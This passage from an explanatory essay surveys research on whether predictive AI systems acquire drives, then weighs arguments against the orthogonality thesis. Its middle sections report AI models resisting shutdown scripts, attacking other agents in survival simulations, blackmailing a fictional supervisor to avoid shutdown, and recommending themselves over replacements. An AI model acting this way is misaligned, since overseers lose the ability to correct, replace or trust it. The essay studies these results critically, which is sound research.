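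Assran and colleagues tested the system in two laboratories that did not appear in its training data. The arm always reached the position in the photograph. It grasped a cup in 65% of trials and a box in 25%. It picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of trials, and did the same with a box in 65%. For these longer tasks, the researchers supplied two intermediate photographs as well as the final one, because prediction errors build up over a long plan.

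This system has an actuator and a world model, and its movements change what its camera sees next. But only z_g, which comes from the goal photograph, makes one future score better than another. If the researchers replaced a photograph of the cup on a shelf with one of the cup on a table, the same predictor would help the arm move the cup to the table instead. With no photograph, the formula would have no value, so the planner could not choose an action. A motionless arm would be easier to predict, but nothing in the planner favours keeping it still.

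Larger predictors have since made such robots more capable without changing where the goal comes from. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained Meta's successor models, which have up to 8 billion parameters, on data from 12 kinds of robot. The largest model grasped objects in 67% of trials, lifted them in 50%, and picked and placed them in 27%. The pick-and-place figure is not comparable with the earlier system's because the new system was given only a single photograph of the final state.

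As the researchers used more computing power, prediction error fell predictably and success at planning rose. One simulated task was to push an object to a new place and then return the arm to its starting position, so the start and goal pictures differed only in where the object was. No model trained with fewer than about 10²² arithmetic operations succeeded. Better prediction made the robots better at reaching the goals in their photographs, as Bostrom's account of intelligence as skill at finding means to ends would predict.

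A robot can also learn more about its own abilities. *Recursive Self-Models for Efficient and Long-Horizon JEPA Planning* (2026) describes a planner that practises on a real arm and learns which intermediate steps the arm can complete. When a cup blocked a drawer, the original Meta system succeeded in 3 of 20 trials. The new planner moved the cup aside first and succeeded in 12. After the researchers halved the size of the movements the arm could make, the planner learned that the arm could no longer complete some steps. It completed 11 of 20 peg insertions, compared with 3 for a competing system whose world model did not reflect the change.

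Across all six tasks, practice raised the new planner's successes from 26 to 64 out of 120. Moving the cup was an instrumental goal, and practice gave the system more information about the effects of its own actions, but both served goals that people had set by supplying photographs.

Another design comes closer to active inference, in which a predicted movement works as a command. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) presents DreamZero, a video generator trained to predict future video and the robot's own movements together. The robot then carries out the predicted movements, with no separate search for the action that best matches a photograph. But the system learned which movements to expect from recorded robot behaviour, so its predictions can reflect the purposes behind that behaviour. A robot that reaches for a cup because many robots in its training data did so has not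 acquired a general desire for control.

### Seeking surprise or avoiding it

Designers can also replace the photograph with a goal about prediction itself. In *Learning to Play With Intrinsically-Motivated, Self-Aware Agents*, Haber, Mrowca and colleagues (2018) put a simulated agent in a ten-by-ten-metre room with one or two objects. It could turn, move around and push nearby objects. One network, the world model, learned to work out which action had produced a change in the camera image. A second, the self-model, learned to predict the size of the world model's errors over the next several steps.

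The agent preferred actions that its self-model predicted would cause large errors. It chose each action a with probability proportional to exp(βσ(a)), where σ(a) is the total predicted error for that action and a larger β makes the preference stronger. For example, if β is 10 and the predicted error is 0.1 for turning away from an object and 0.3 for pushing it, the agent is about 7.4 times as likely to push the object as to turn away.

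At first, the agent mostly moved itself around, and its prediction errors fell as it learned the effects of moving. The errors then rose because it turned to the objects, which were harder to predict. It came to interact with an object in about 60% of frames, far more than an agent that acted at random. An agent that looked 40 steps ahead learned to bring two objects together and play with both, but one that looked only 5 steps ahead did not.

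Reversing the sign of β would give an agent with the same body, world model and self-model the opposite preference. In the example, it would be about 7.4 times as likely to turn away as to push, and would tend to avoid objects, much like the surprise-minimiser in the dark-room problem. The two agents differ only in the objective their designers add, so the direction of the drive depends on that objective.

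Rewarding an agent for prediction error has a well-known flaw. If the agent presses an object straight into the floor, the object stays still however hard it presses, so the world model can't work out the force from the images. The agent might keep pressing forever because the error never goes away. For the same reason, it could keep watching static on a television.

In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) describe a common remedy, which is to reward the reduction in error instead of the error itself. An agent would then get no reward for static if its prediction error stayed at 0.9, but would get 0.2 for a toy if the error fell from 0.5 to 0.3. They argue that current language-model agents lack this kind of curiosity. An agent investigating a new material might test many ideas and keep the results in its context, but the underlying model does not change. A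 curious agent would choose the experiment it expected to improve its predictions most and retain what it learned from the result.

Amayuelas and colleagues leave open whether some of this could happen inside a language model as it reads its context. If they are right about the usual design, tools let a language model explore but don't give it a drive to learn, which a designer would have to add.

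### Language-model agents that can run out of energy

Some experiments seem to show language models developing a drive that nobody gave them. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put agents on a 30-by-30 grid based on Sugarscape, a classic simulation in which simple creatures compete for food. An agent used 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stand still, and each food source supplied 50. It could also share energy, reproduce, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. The instructions explained these rules but did not tell the agents to survive.

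When food was plentiful, agents based on GPT-4o-mini multiplied exponentially. In a harsher test, two agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials and two Gemini models in 50%. The other five models never attacked, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared its energy in 83% of trials. The reported rates are all multiples of one sixth, so each probably comes from about six trials.

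Masumori and Ikegami also told agents to collect treasure within 20 steps. When the route was safe, most models always complied. When the only route crossed poison that would soon kill them, compliance by GPT-4o and two other models fell from 100% to 33%. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still complied every time. Avoiding the poison may reflect a preference for survival itself, but it may also serve the task, since a dead agent can't collect treasure.

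The researchers also wrote the instructions as if each agent were a living creature. They wrote that an agent without energy would "die", listed its parent and descendants, and asked for its "thoughts and feelings". When they added one sentence saying that the agent was a player in a simulation game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell from 83% to 17%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's remained at 50%. A strong survival drive should not depend so heavily on one sentence, although six trials are too few to measure the change precisely.

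Later simulations have added longer histories and tied thinking more closely to survival. In *TerraLingua* (2026), one agent repeatedly took energy from another, which took some back and described this as self-defence. In *The Energy Society* (2026), agents used up energy with every word they produced, but they were also told to maximise either their own energy or the group's, so saving energy was part of the task.

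*OpenLife* (2026) ran six agents for about twelve weeks without assigning them a task. Each call to a language model used some of an agent's budget, and an agent that ran out counted as dead. The agents learned to save, wait and change their strategies. But the designers had organised each agent around its own persistence, and people repaired failures during the run. The designers call the project a proof of concept, not a controlled experiment. It shows that language models can pursue survival when an agent's designers make it the central concern, but not that they would do so otherwise.

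### Models that avoid being switched off

In one shutdown experiment, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, which studies risks from AI, gave thirteen models a series of math problems. Partway through, each model learned that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

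When the researchers told the models to allow the shutdown, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5, 2% for o3 and 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell only to 67% when they made it clear that the shutdown mattered even if it interrupted the task, but it fell to 2% when they said that the shutdown instruction took priority over all others.

A team at Google DeepMind then made the instructions clearer. When the team told three models that they could shut themselves down by continuing to ask for the next problem, the models stopped resisting. They also did not resist when the team explained that they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system. If the models had been trying to survive, that explanation should have given them more reason to resist. The result fits better with the view that the models resisted earlier because it was unclear which of two instructions to follow.

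Thorstad adds that the task involved no serious harm, that one study of one task can't support a broad conclusion, and that the persistent resistance came mainly from Grok 4. These points limit what we can infer from the experiment about future disasters, but it is still surprising that some models got round an explicit shutdown notice to finish some mathematics.

### Four explanations for self-preservation

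Masumori and Ikegami attribute their results to imitation. People have written a lot about avoiding death, so a model that has learned to predict human text may continue a story about a starving creature by having the creature try to survive. This explains why calling the situation a game could make such a difference.

*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) provides more direct evidence that training on text can produce the behaviour. Researchers trained models on short answers in which an AI argued that shutting it down would destroy useful context and leave work unfinished. The models then made similar arguments across 36 new situations, in conversations of up to eight turns. A judging model scored one example 8 out of 10 for self-preservation. In that example, the trained model openly argued for its continued operation but did not refuse or deceive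 anyone.

A model may also favour whatever role it is asked to play. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) asked 23 models whether a company should replace one AI system with a slightly better one. Each model answered once as the existing system and once as the proposed replacement, with the same performance figures. The researchers counted how often a model recommended itself in both roles.

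Thirteen of the 23 models recommended themselves in both roles in more than 40% of cases. They often warned of switching costs that the prompt had not mentioned when they were the existing system, but dismissed the same costs when they were the replacement. A model choosing at random would recommend itself both times in 25% of cases, but it would recommend its rival both times equally often, which hardly ever happened. The models therefore favored their assigned role. This doesn't necessarily mean that they had a lasting attachment to themselves, because each changed its recommendation when the researchers gave it the other role.

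*Survive at All Costs* (2026) reports that models under threat still behaved in risky ways at a similar rate when the researchers removed the risky options from a list of choices, or removed the list. The models were therefore not just picking a dramatic option because it was offered, though they could still have been imitating what a threatened character would do.

The assigned task best explains the shutdown results. Like the warehouse robot that needs a charged battery, a model can finish its task only if it stays on. The DeepMind team found that models complied when told to finish the task first and then shut down, which removed the conflict. Resisting shutdown in order to finish a task is instrumental convergence, though clear instructions can override it. The ability to run commands gave the models a way to pursue a goal the researchers had already given them.

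An assigned task can't explain the attacks in the two-agent simulation, where there was none. It also doesn't easily explain the results of an Anthropic experiment in which a Claude model read fictional emails from which it could infer that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. In another version, the researchers assigned no goal and said that the replacement system would have the same priorities, yet most of the models they tested still resorted to blackmail. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) points out that researchers in such tests had deliberately removed the acceptable alternatives, so the blackmail rates are weak evidence of how models behave in ordinary use.

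Reinforcement learning could produce a more general tendency to get past obstacles. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* reports that Palisade's researchers suggest that rewarding models for solving mathematics and programming problems may contribute to resistance to shutdown. A model rewarded only for finished work might learn to treat a shutdown script as another problem to get past.

The role-reversal experiment gives this idea little support. The version of Alibaba's Qwen3-30B trained to reason recommended itself both times in 33% of cases, compared with 77% for the ordinary version. The two versions had different training, but Migliarini and colleagues also tested a single OpenAI model at different settings. It favoured itself in 70% of cases when it reasoned briefly and 38% when it reasoned at length. More reasoning reduced this bias, but the test did not interrupt a task, and a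 habit of removing obstacles should matter most during an interruption. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured itself in only 3.5% of cases, which the researchers attribute to safety training.

The last possibility is that the drive comes from prediction itself. None of these experiments tests it well. The models had all been trained further after learning to predict text, and nothing rewarded them for predicting their new surroundings accurately. The theory also implies that they would try to make their surroundings more predictable, which is more specific than trying to survive. In the Sugarscape world, agents based on GPT-4.1-mini did settle down once they had plenty of energy, but those based on GPT-4o kept exploring.

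### An experiment that could separate them

The obvious test is to take one pretrained predictor, give it no task, and compare its behaviour with and without actuators. Any difference must come from what the model sees later or what it learns from the results, because connecting its output to a motor changes nothing inside the model. If its settings are fixed and its input is the same, it will produce the same range of outputs with or without the motor.

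Researchers would therefore need to keep training the model on what happens next. They could let one copy control a small simulated world and train it to predict what it observes. A second copy would learn from the same observations, but its outputs would not affect the world. This is a stricter version of the control condition in the mobile experiments, where the mobile moved regardless of what the baby did. If only the first copy began to choose actions that made the world easier to predict, or kept it running, the cause would have to be its influence over the data.

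The researchers could then change one other condition at a time. Each explanation predicts a different result:

| Source of the behaviour | A change that should weaken it | A change that should not |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human text | Removing stories about survival from the training text | Removing the task |
| Assigned task | Removing the task, or shutting down only after it is finished | Removing stories about survival |
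| Reinforcement learning | Using the model from before that stage | Removing stories about survival |
| Prediction itself | Disconnecting the outputs from the world | Removing the task, the stories and reinforcement learning |

The wording would also have to be neutral. Researchers could tell the model that a counter will reach zero and the record will end, rather than that it will die without energy. If the self-protective behaviour then disappeared, imitation would be the most likely cause of that behaviour.

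The training method could still determine the outcome. Krueger and colleagues' results suggest that the two copies should behave much alike under ordinary gradient descent. If the researchers instead ran many connected copies and kept those with the smallest errors, some might learn to simplify their world. An experiment that didn't compare the two training methods could wrongly attribute this behavior to the actuators.

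## Whether this undermines the independence of intelligence and goals

Some predictors learn to steer when engineers select them for accuracy after deployment, and animals want many things because they have bodies to maintain. Several writers have concluded from facts like these that Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is false. Whether they are right depends on which reading of the thesis they attack. The possibility reading is that a highly intelligent mind could have almost any final goal. The strong reading is that giving a mind a strange goal adds no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself. The likelihood reading is that we can infer almost nothing about a mind's goals from its intelligence.

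Dung argues in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that to undermine the thesis, a critic has to show that a system needs particular final goals to have or learn certain problem-solving abilities. Showing that intelligent systems often behave alike isn't enough, because the same behaviour can serve many different goals.

### An optimiser that has to model itself

The self-reference argument concerns an AI with a world model, a goal, and a process that searches for actions to serve the goal. It starts from the premise that the AI is embodied, meaning that it is part of the world it models.

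1. An AI needs an accurate model of the physical world to change it effectively.
2. The AI is part of that world, and a powerful AI is an important part, so its model must include the AI itself.
3. The search process can therefore find actions that alter the AI's own world model, including ones that make the goal look achieved when it isn't.
4. An AI that corrupts its world model stops being an effective optimiser.
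5. A powerful AI must therefore value keeping its world model intact, so it can't have just any values.

Supporters accept that orthogonality holds fully for an AI that optimises a closed world such as a chess game. They also warn that a world model much cleverer than the search process might mislead it into making the model's mistaken predictions come true. For example, if the model wrongly predicted that a bank would close, it might feed the search process false reports until the search process closed the bank.

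Critics reply that an accurate model is useful for almost any goal, so an agent can protect its model without valuing it for its own sake. Suppose an AI wants a bank to stay open. If it lends the bank money, the bank has a 90% chance of staying open. If it instead alters its own records to show an open bank, the real bank has only a 60% chance. An AI that uses its current model to predict what will happen to the bank prefers the loan. It would prefer to alter the records only if its goal were for the records to show an open bank. It would then be competently pursuing a goal its designers did not intend, which is a problem for them but doesn't contradict the thesis that intelligence and goals are independent.

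Supporters make an exception for an AI that is about to be destroyed, since its model will soon be useless. This suggests protecting the model is an instrumental goal, because an AI wouldn't drop a final goal when pursuing it stopped being useful for something else.

Critics also object that the argument treats the world model and the search process as rival agents, which would be a strange way to design an AI. A model would learn to deceive the search process only if something selected its predictions for their effects, which ordinary training on observed outcomes doesn't do.

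The argument identifies some goals that an intelligent agent couldn't pursue for long, such as wrecking its own world model. Stuart Armstrong, who helped design the counterfactual oracle, makes a similar concession in *General purpose intelligence*, writing that the thesis is false if taken literally. His counterexamples include an agent that wants to impress people who want it to be an idiot, and one that wants to prove a mathematical statement that it defines as unprovable for any more intelligent version of itself. He also excludes goals that are too complicated to use, such as one that takes five years to check each time.

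Armstrong then defends a narrower thesis: "High-intelligence agents can exist having more or less any final goals". It covers goals of manageable complexity that don't refer to the agent's own intelligence. To deny it, a critic has to name a goal that no efficient real-world algorithm could have. This would mean that a society would fail to build such an algorithm even if it tried for a million years, and that no possible course of training or evolution could produce one. Armstrong considers these extraordinarily strong claims.

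The self-reference argument extends his exception from goals about the agent's intelligence to goals about any of the machinery behind it. Intelligence would still be independent of nearly every other goal, such as making paperclips or calculating digits of pi. The argument barely weakens the strong reading either. If a powerful AI did need a built-in rule against corrupting its model, the same rule would work for almost every goal, so adding it would be part of the work of building an intelligent agent.

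### Plugging a predictor into any goal

One of Armstrong's arguments for the thesis depends on prediction. Suppose engineers could build an oracle that accurately answered any question about the world, including what would happen if someone took a certain action. They could connect it to a human-level AI with any goal they liked. That AI would query the oracle about the results of each possible action and take the one that best served its goal. The combination would be a superintelligent agent with the chosen goal, so anyone who denies the thesis must also deny that such an oracle is possible. Meta's robot arm works roughly this way on a small scale, using one world model to reach whatever scene the researchers photograph.

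The closing remark of *Predictors as Agents* is an objection to combinations of this kind. The essay considers a system made of a predictor, trained for accuracy, and a policy, which chooses actions to serve some goal. Its reasoning has five steps:

1. The policy's choices depend on the predictor's forecasts.
2. Those choices affect what the predictor later observes, so several different forecasts could each come true.
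3. The predictor gives whichever of these forecasts it scores best on.
4. It can therefore steer the whole system towards predictable outcomes, even when others would serve the policy's goal better.
5. So engineers can't connect any predictor to any goal and rely on the combination to pursue that goal well.

Suppose the policy's goal is to save a bank, and it can lend the bank money. If the predictor forecasts that a loan would be useless, the policy doesn't lend, the bank is certain to fail, and nobody tests the forecast about the loan. If the predictor instead gives the bank an 80% chance with a loan, the policy lends, and the bank survives four times in five. The second forecast is better for the policy's goal, but it gives the predictor an expected squared error of 0.16, compared with zero for the first.

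The author's retraction removes the third step for predictors that learn by matching observed outcomes. The step remains for predictors that engineers select for their accuracy in use, and for predictors that compare forecasts by their expected scores.

A weaker version of the remark holds even under ordinary training. The predictor would keep giving each self-consistent forecast as often as before, regardless of which one suited the policy's goal. Something other than the goal would then determine what happened, and a policy that saw only one forecast couldn't correct this.

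But this is a fault in one design. The possibility reading requires only that some intelligent agent could pursue each goal, not that every predictor could serve every goal. Engineers can also repair the design. For instance, Scientist AI's scaffold uses an explicit rule to choose among self-consistent forecasts, and that rule could express almost any goal.

The remark counts more against the strong reading. If a predictor has learned to steer, an engineer who wants to give the system a goal must first remove that habit or work around it. This extra difficulty would be minor if a calm, repetitive world would satisfy the goal, but major for a goal such as encouraging new kinds of art. However, it would come from how engineers had selected the predictor, and an equally accurate predictor with different training might not have the habit.

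### Expectations that work as desires

Active inference suggests a more direct argument, because it describes beliefs and desires in the same mathematical terms:

1. An agent's desires are expectations that it acts to make true.
2. Becoming more intelligent involves improving one's expectations.
3. So becoming more intelligent changes one's desires.
4. Intelligence and goals therefore can't vary independently.

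The third step follows only if the same expectations serve as both beliefs and desires. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026) report in *Active Inference* that some researchers treat everything in a predictive model as one kind of expectation, while others think that explaining action requires separate states that work like desires. Wilson and colleagues, who include Karl Friston, take the second view and write that active inference "explicitly preserves" the distinction between beliefs and desires. An agent's beliefs are its estimates of the hidden state of the world, and its desires are its prior preferences, so it can believe that it is in one state while wanting to observe something else.

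Wilson and colleagues give the example of a T-shaped maze in which the agent may find cheese or receive a shock, and can look at a cue before choosing an arm. If an engineer made the agent prefer shocks to cheese but left its beliefs about the maze unchanged, it would head for the shock. Wilson and colleagues also suggest that, as agents get better at exploring, people will have to control them by adjusting their prior preferences instead of restricting them from outside. Such adjustments would be of little use if better beliefs determined an agent's preferences.

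*Predictive Coding* (2021), a review of a closely related theory of the brain, likewise treats goals as something that must come from outside inference. Modellers usually add them as set points, which correspond mathematically to prior beliefs.

Levine showed that almost any preference over observations can take this form. Suppose a machine assigns a utility of 2 to seeing a bank closed and 0 to seeing it open. If each prior probability is proportional to the exponential of the utility, the machine's prior preference assigns a probability of 88% to a closed bank and 12% to an open one. Swapping the two probabilities produces a machine with the opposite goal and the same world model. Active inference therefore provides a common notation for goals without restricting which goals an agent can have.

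This method covers only preferences about what the agent will observe, so it leaves out a parent's wish for her children to be happy after her death. Armstrong's paper relied on AIXI, an idealised agent with unlimited computing power, to show that maximum intelligence could serve any goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out in a comment on the paper that AIXI has a similar limit, because it can pursue only goals about its own sensory data, and Armstrong accepted the correction. These limits apply to particular designs, and the possibility reading allows a different design for each goal.

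The merger argument is more persuasive for versions of active inference in which one learned model supplies both predictions and goals. Such a system might come to want cold rooms because it had learned to expect them. But a second system could learn equally well in warm rooms and come to want those. The two would be equally intelligent and have opposite goals, so even here goals would depend more on experience than on intelligence.

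### Beliefs that depend on goals

Another argument runs in the opposite direction, from goals to beliefs:

1. A real mind can't model everything, so it has to decide what is relevant.
2. What is relevant depends on what the mind values.
3. A mind's beliefs therefore depend on its values.
4. So nobody can build a general intelligence first and then attach whatever values they like.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* connects the first step to the frame problem, the difficulty of working out which facts matter to a decision. If 20 yes-or-no facts might affect an outcome, there are about a million combinations to consider, and with 40 there are about a trillion. An intelligence without values would have no way to narrow the search. Organisms manage because evolution has given them shortcuts, such as a dislike of bitter tastes, which makes an animal spit out a berry that might poison it. According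 to the paper, language models absorb human values along with human knowledge, which helps them focus on what is relevant, so the orthogonality thesis does not apply to them.

A well-known result in control theory suggests instead that intelligence and goals can be independent. Under broad conditions, the best controller for a system it can't fully observe can be split into one part that estimates the system's state and another that uses the estimate to choose actions. On a ship, for example, a navigator could work out the position and a captain could choose the course. If the captain picked a new destination, the navigator's methods wouldn't have to change.

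But this result assumes enough computing power to find the best policy. A navigator with limited time would study only the waters the captain meant to cross. All real minds have limited resources, so the third step of the argument is right about them.

The fourth step is too strong. The need to judge relevance shows that a limited mind must have some values, but not which ones. An agent that wanted paperclips would pay attention to steel prices and wire-bending machines, and its goal would narrow the search just as hunger does. People can also change what they treat as relevant. In Armstrong's example, a person with a gun to her head might work hard at almost any task the gunman chose. The threat would change what she was trying to do, but not her intelligence.

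Training can also redirect language models toward different goals. Williams and colleagues trained models on users' approval, and the models kept their knowledge of people and used it to find the few users who would reward harmful advice. They did this even though they had learned from text full of human values.

### Neither independent nor locked together

In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues more broadly that greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values without leading every agent to the same ones. Taylor rejects both the strong reading of orthogonality and the "diagonality thesis", on which all minds' final goals converge as intelligence increases. Taylor also argues that an agent does not divide neatly into beliefs that converge and values that stay fixed.

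One of Taylor's arguments concerns the concepts in which an agent expresses its goals:

1. An agent defines its goals in terms of the things it thinks exist.
2. More intelligent agents revise their view of what exists.
3. Nobody has found a satisfactory general way to translate an old goal into new concepts.
4. So an agent's goals tend to change as it becomes more intelligent.

An AI that wanted to keep banks open might start out thinking of a bank as a building with a counter and a vault. As it learned more, it would encounter payment apps and investment funds that resemble banks in some ways, and its original goal wouldn't determine which of them counted as banks. Taylor suggests that even making paperclips is most natural as a goal for a mind of about human intelligence.

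Taylor also points to logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. It works like a betting market in which programs trade on whether statements are true and a theorem prover settles the bets. Some statements can be neither proved nor disproved, and different versions of the method can end up giving them different probabilities, so reasoning doesn't always lead to one answer. But those probabilities change as the method makes its beliefs more consistent. If values behave like these beliefs, intelligence will influence them without fully determining them.

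A third argument is that it can be impossible to tell a person's beliefs from their values by their choices alone. Suppose a man thinks the chance of rain is one in three. He gains 6 points from carrying an umbrella if it rains and loses 2 if it doesn't, so he expects to gain about 0.67. A woman thinks the chance is one in two but cares half as much about what happens in the rain. She gains 3 points from carrying an umbrella if it rains and loses 2 if it doesn't, so she expects to gain 0.5. Both take umbrellas. If all her stakes are half of his in the rain and equal to his when it's dry, they will always make the same choice. Taylor infers that intelligence, because it affects beliefs, probably affects values too.

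Taylor considers this argument weaker than some of the others, and it is weakest for predictors. A forecaster states its probabilities, so anyone can compare them with the weather. If it rained on a third of such days, the woman's forecasts would be less accurate than the man's, and we could tell that they differed partly in their beliefs.

Taylor's point about shared machinery is more relevant to predictors. A goal takes less extra code if it reuses something the mind already contains. A predictor already calculates how surprising its inputs are, so a designer could add a few lines to turn it into an agent that avoids surprise. An agent that seeks paperclips would also need code to recognise paperclips. When a goal reuses code from the intelligent part, the whole program is shorter than the two lengths added together, contrary to what the strong reading implies. This gives some reason to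 expect goals about predictability to arise more easily in predictors than in other systems, although it doesn't show that they will.

Taylor also doubts the possibility reading in one respect. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea might pay a little for each swap and end up with the original drink and less money. Very intelligent agents would probably avoid such preferences, so high intelligence may be incompatible with some inconsistent values. But this restricts only the structure of an agent's goals, not their subject, since an agent can consistently want as many paperclips as possible.

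Armstrong argues against the stronger claim that goals converge. An AI that wanted to keep its goal would try to build successors with the same goal, and would watch for the kind of drift that Taylor describes. Goals would converge only if nearly all such attempts failed, even when the builder knew about the danger. This argument is weaker against obliqueness, which allows some goals to survive and others to change. An AI can't easily preserve a goal if it no longer knows what the goal refers to.

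In a comment on Taylor's essay, the writer Wei Dai pointed out that the choice of which AI to build still matters unless all superintelligent systems end up with the same values. Taylor guesses that intelligence and values are about three degrees from perfect alignment, but admits it is unclear what this figure would measure. The arguments are good reasons to doubt the strong and likelihood readings, but they don't show how large the effect is.

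### If survival were the only final goal

The embodied view of drives leads to the most sweeping objection. Bruiger (2021), in *The Value Alignment Problem*, argues along these lines:

1. A true agent is a system that produces and maintains itself, as an organism does.
2. The final goal of such a system is its own existence, and its other goals serve that one.
3. A machine that doesn't maintain itself isn't an agent and has no goals of its own.
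4. So no agent can have an arbitrary final goal.

On this view, Bostrom has the order backwards when he treats self-preservation as a means to some other end. Bruiger writes that if people ordered a chess computer to take over the internet to improve its play, the result might be catastrophic, but the people would have made the insane decision, not the computer.

The conclusion depends mostly on the definition of an agent. A robot that skilfully sorted goods in a warehouse, and changed its methods when they stopped working, would pass Kenton and colleagues' test for agency without maintaining itself. Refusing to call it an agent wouldn't change what it did. The second premise is doubtful even for organisms, since people sometimes die for a cause. Bruiger accepts that people pursue goals contrary to their survival, but thinks this freedom is limited.

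Bruiger makes a better point about instrumental convergence. A machine given a task won't remove every obstacle to it unless it also has some tendency to optimise. A calculator does nothing to stop someone switching it off halfway through a sum. But engineers build the tendency to optimise into planners. The robot that moved a cup out of the way of a drawer had only a photograph as its goal, and its planner searched for a way to match it.

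The argument is most plausible as a claim about likelihood. If machines had to maintain themselves and only the survivors were copied, we would expect many of them to value survival. We would expect this because of how they were selected, and we would expect it of simple machines as well as clever ones.

### Control as a means to accuracy

Most of the behaviour in this dispute is compatible with orthogonality because it is instrumental. A forecaster that influences banks in order to reduce its errors still aims only for accuracy. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) treats orthogonality and instrumental convergence as separate premises in the argument that AI could be catastrophic. An agent might seek power whatever its final goal, and its intelligence would not guarantee that the goal was good.

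Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, explains the relationship using Aristotle's idea of hypothetical necessity, in which some conditions are necessary only if a thing is to achieve a certain end. For example, a forecaster has to keep running only if it still has forecasts to make. Fourie says the ends of AI systems come from outside, through design, training and use. He also allows for behaviour that no end requires, which can arise by accident when training methods, users and surroundings interact. If a predictor acquired steering through selection and kept steering after this stopped improving its accuracy, the steering might be an accident of this kind.

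Changing the final goal is a good way to tell whether a drive for control is instrumental. Suppose engineers began to reward the bank forecaster for leaving depositors' behaviour unchanged. Its knowledge of how depositors react would be just as useful, but it would use that knowledge to avoid influencing them. Reversing the sign in the formula of Haber and colleagues' simulated agent would likewise make the same world model serve the opposite goal.

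To refute the possibility reading, critics would need to show that a predictor can't become highly capable without seeking control for its own sake. Csaky's proof counts against that claim, at least in his simple mathematical worlds, because it shows that a system can predict perfectly and have no control at all. Current training methods also suggest that abilities and goals can vary separately. Dung notes that engineers can train a system to be excellent at maximising almost any reward, including a meaningless one. For example, a game-playing program may learn to move in circles forever because that earns points.

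One question Dung leaves open is whether such a wide range of rewards could also produce the broad abilities that real-world tasks require. Some goals might make learning harder. For example, an agent that wanted never to affect anything would have trouble learning by experiment, though it might still learn from recordings of other agents' experiments.

It is also unclear whether the reasoning extends to systems trained without rewards. Some philosophers argue that a system trained only on examples can't have goals. If so, a pure predictor would not be a counterexample to the thesis, which is about agents, because it would have intelligence in Bostrom's sense but no final goal.

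### Two kinds of intelligence in the argument for risk

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the thesis on one understanding of intelligence but object to how people use it. They set out the usual argument for existential risk as follows:

1. People may well build a superintelligent AI, and they would be unable to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
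3. Superintelligent AI therefore poses an existential risk.

In their view, the first premise is about general intelligence, meaning human abilities taken much further, while the second is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end. If "intelligence" means something different in each premise, the conclusion doesn't follow.

Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier with a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order, while the general has to keep asking what the problem is, and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. A chess program is like the soldier, because it has no information about anything beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to realise that it could win more games by acquiring computers or preventing people from switching it off. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that could think so broadly would never consider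 whether some things matter more than chess.

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. A superintelligent AI could reflect on its goal, but it would need some standard for judging the alternatives. If it wanted paperclips, it would consider whether keeping this goal or switching to another would lead to more paperclips, and would nearly always keep it. An exception would be if a more powerful AI threatened to destroy every paperclip unless it switched, and promised to maintain a large supply if it did.

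In their question, Müller and Cannon also assume that an intelligent machine would conclude that other things matter more than its goal. Häggström distinguishes being able to consider a claim from being able to conclude it is true. A very intelligent machine can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but is less likely than a foolish one to believe it. Similarly, a machine that cares only about winning at Go can consider the claim that killing people is bad, but may judge it false if it takes "bad" to mean "leading to fewer wins".

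Häggström acknowledges that this reply could fail if there are objective moral truths, if any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and if knowing them is enough to make the agent act on them. All three claims are controversial. He also admits that his reply is partly circular, because it assumes that an agent can have a stable goal like making paperclips. If moral knowledge could override such goals, that would count against both the strong and possibility readings, but for reasons unrelated to prediction or embodiment.

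He credits Armstrong with the picture of an AI's goal moving through a space of possible goals as the AI reflects. The goal could come to rest almost anywhere if orthogonality is true, but in only one place if every intelligent agent discovers and obeys the same morality. Taylor proposes something close to an intermediate case, with more than one resting place but fewer than orthogonality allows. Designers would then have to start the AI near a resting place that people could live with.

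The arguments bear on different readings of the thesis and succeed to different degrees:

| Argument | Reading it touches | Does it succeed? |
|---|---|---|
| A powerful AI must model and protect itself | Possibility | Only for goals that damage the agent's own intelligence |
| A predictor can't serve every goal | Strong | Partly, for predictors that have learned to steer or that choose between self-consistent forecasts |
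| Active inference merges belief and desire | Possibility and strong | No, because almost any preference over observations can be a prior |
| Beliefs depend on goals | Strong | Partly: a limited mind needs some values, but not particular ones |
| Intelligence changes values (obliqueness) | Strong and likelihood | Probably, though nobody has measured the effect |
| Survival is an agent's only final goal | Possibility | No, unless one defines agents as self-maintaining |
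| The risk argument uses two kinds of intelligence | None directly; it challenges how people use the thesis | Only if moral insight can change an agent's final goal |
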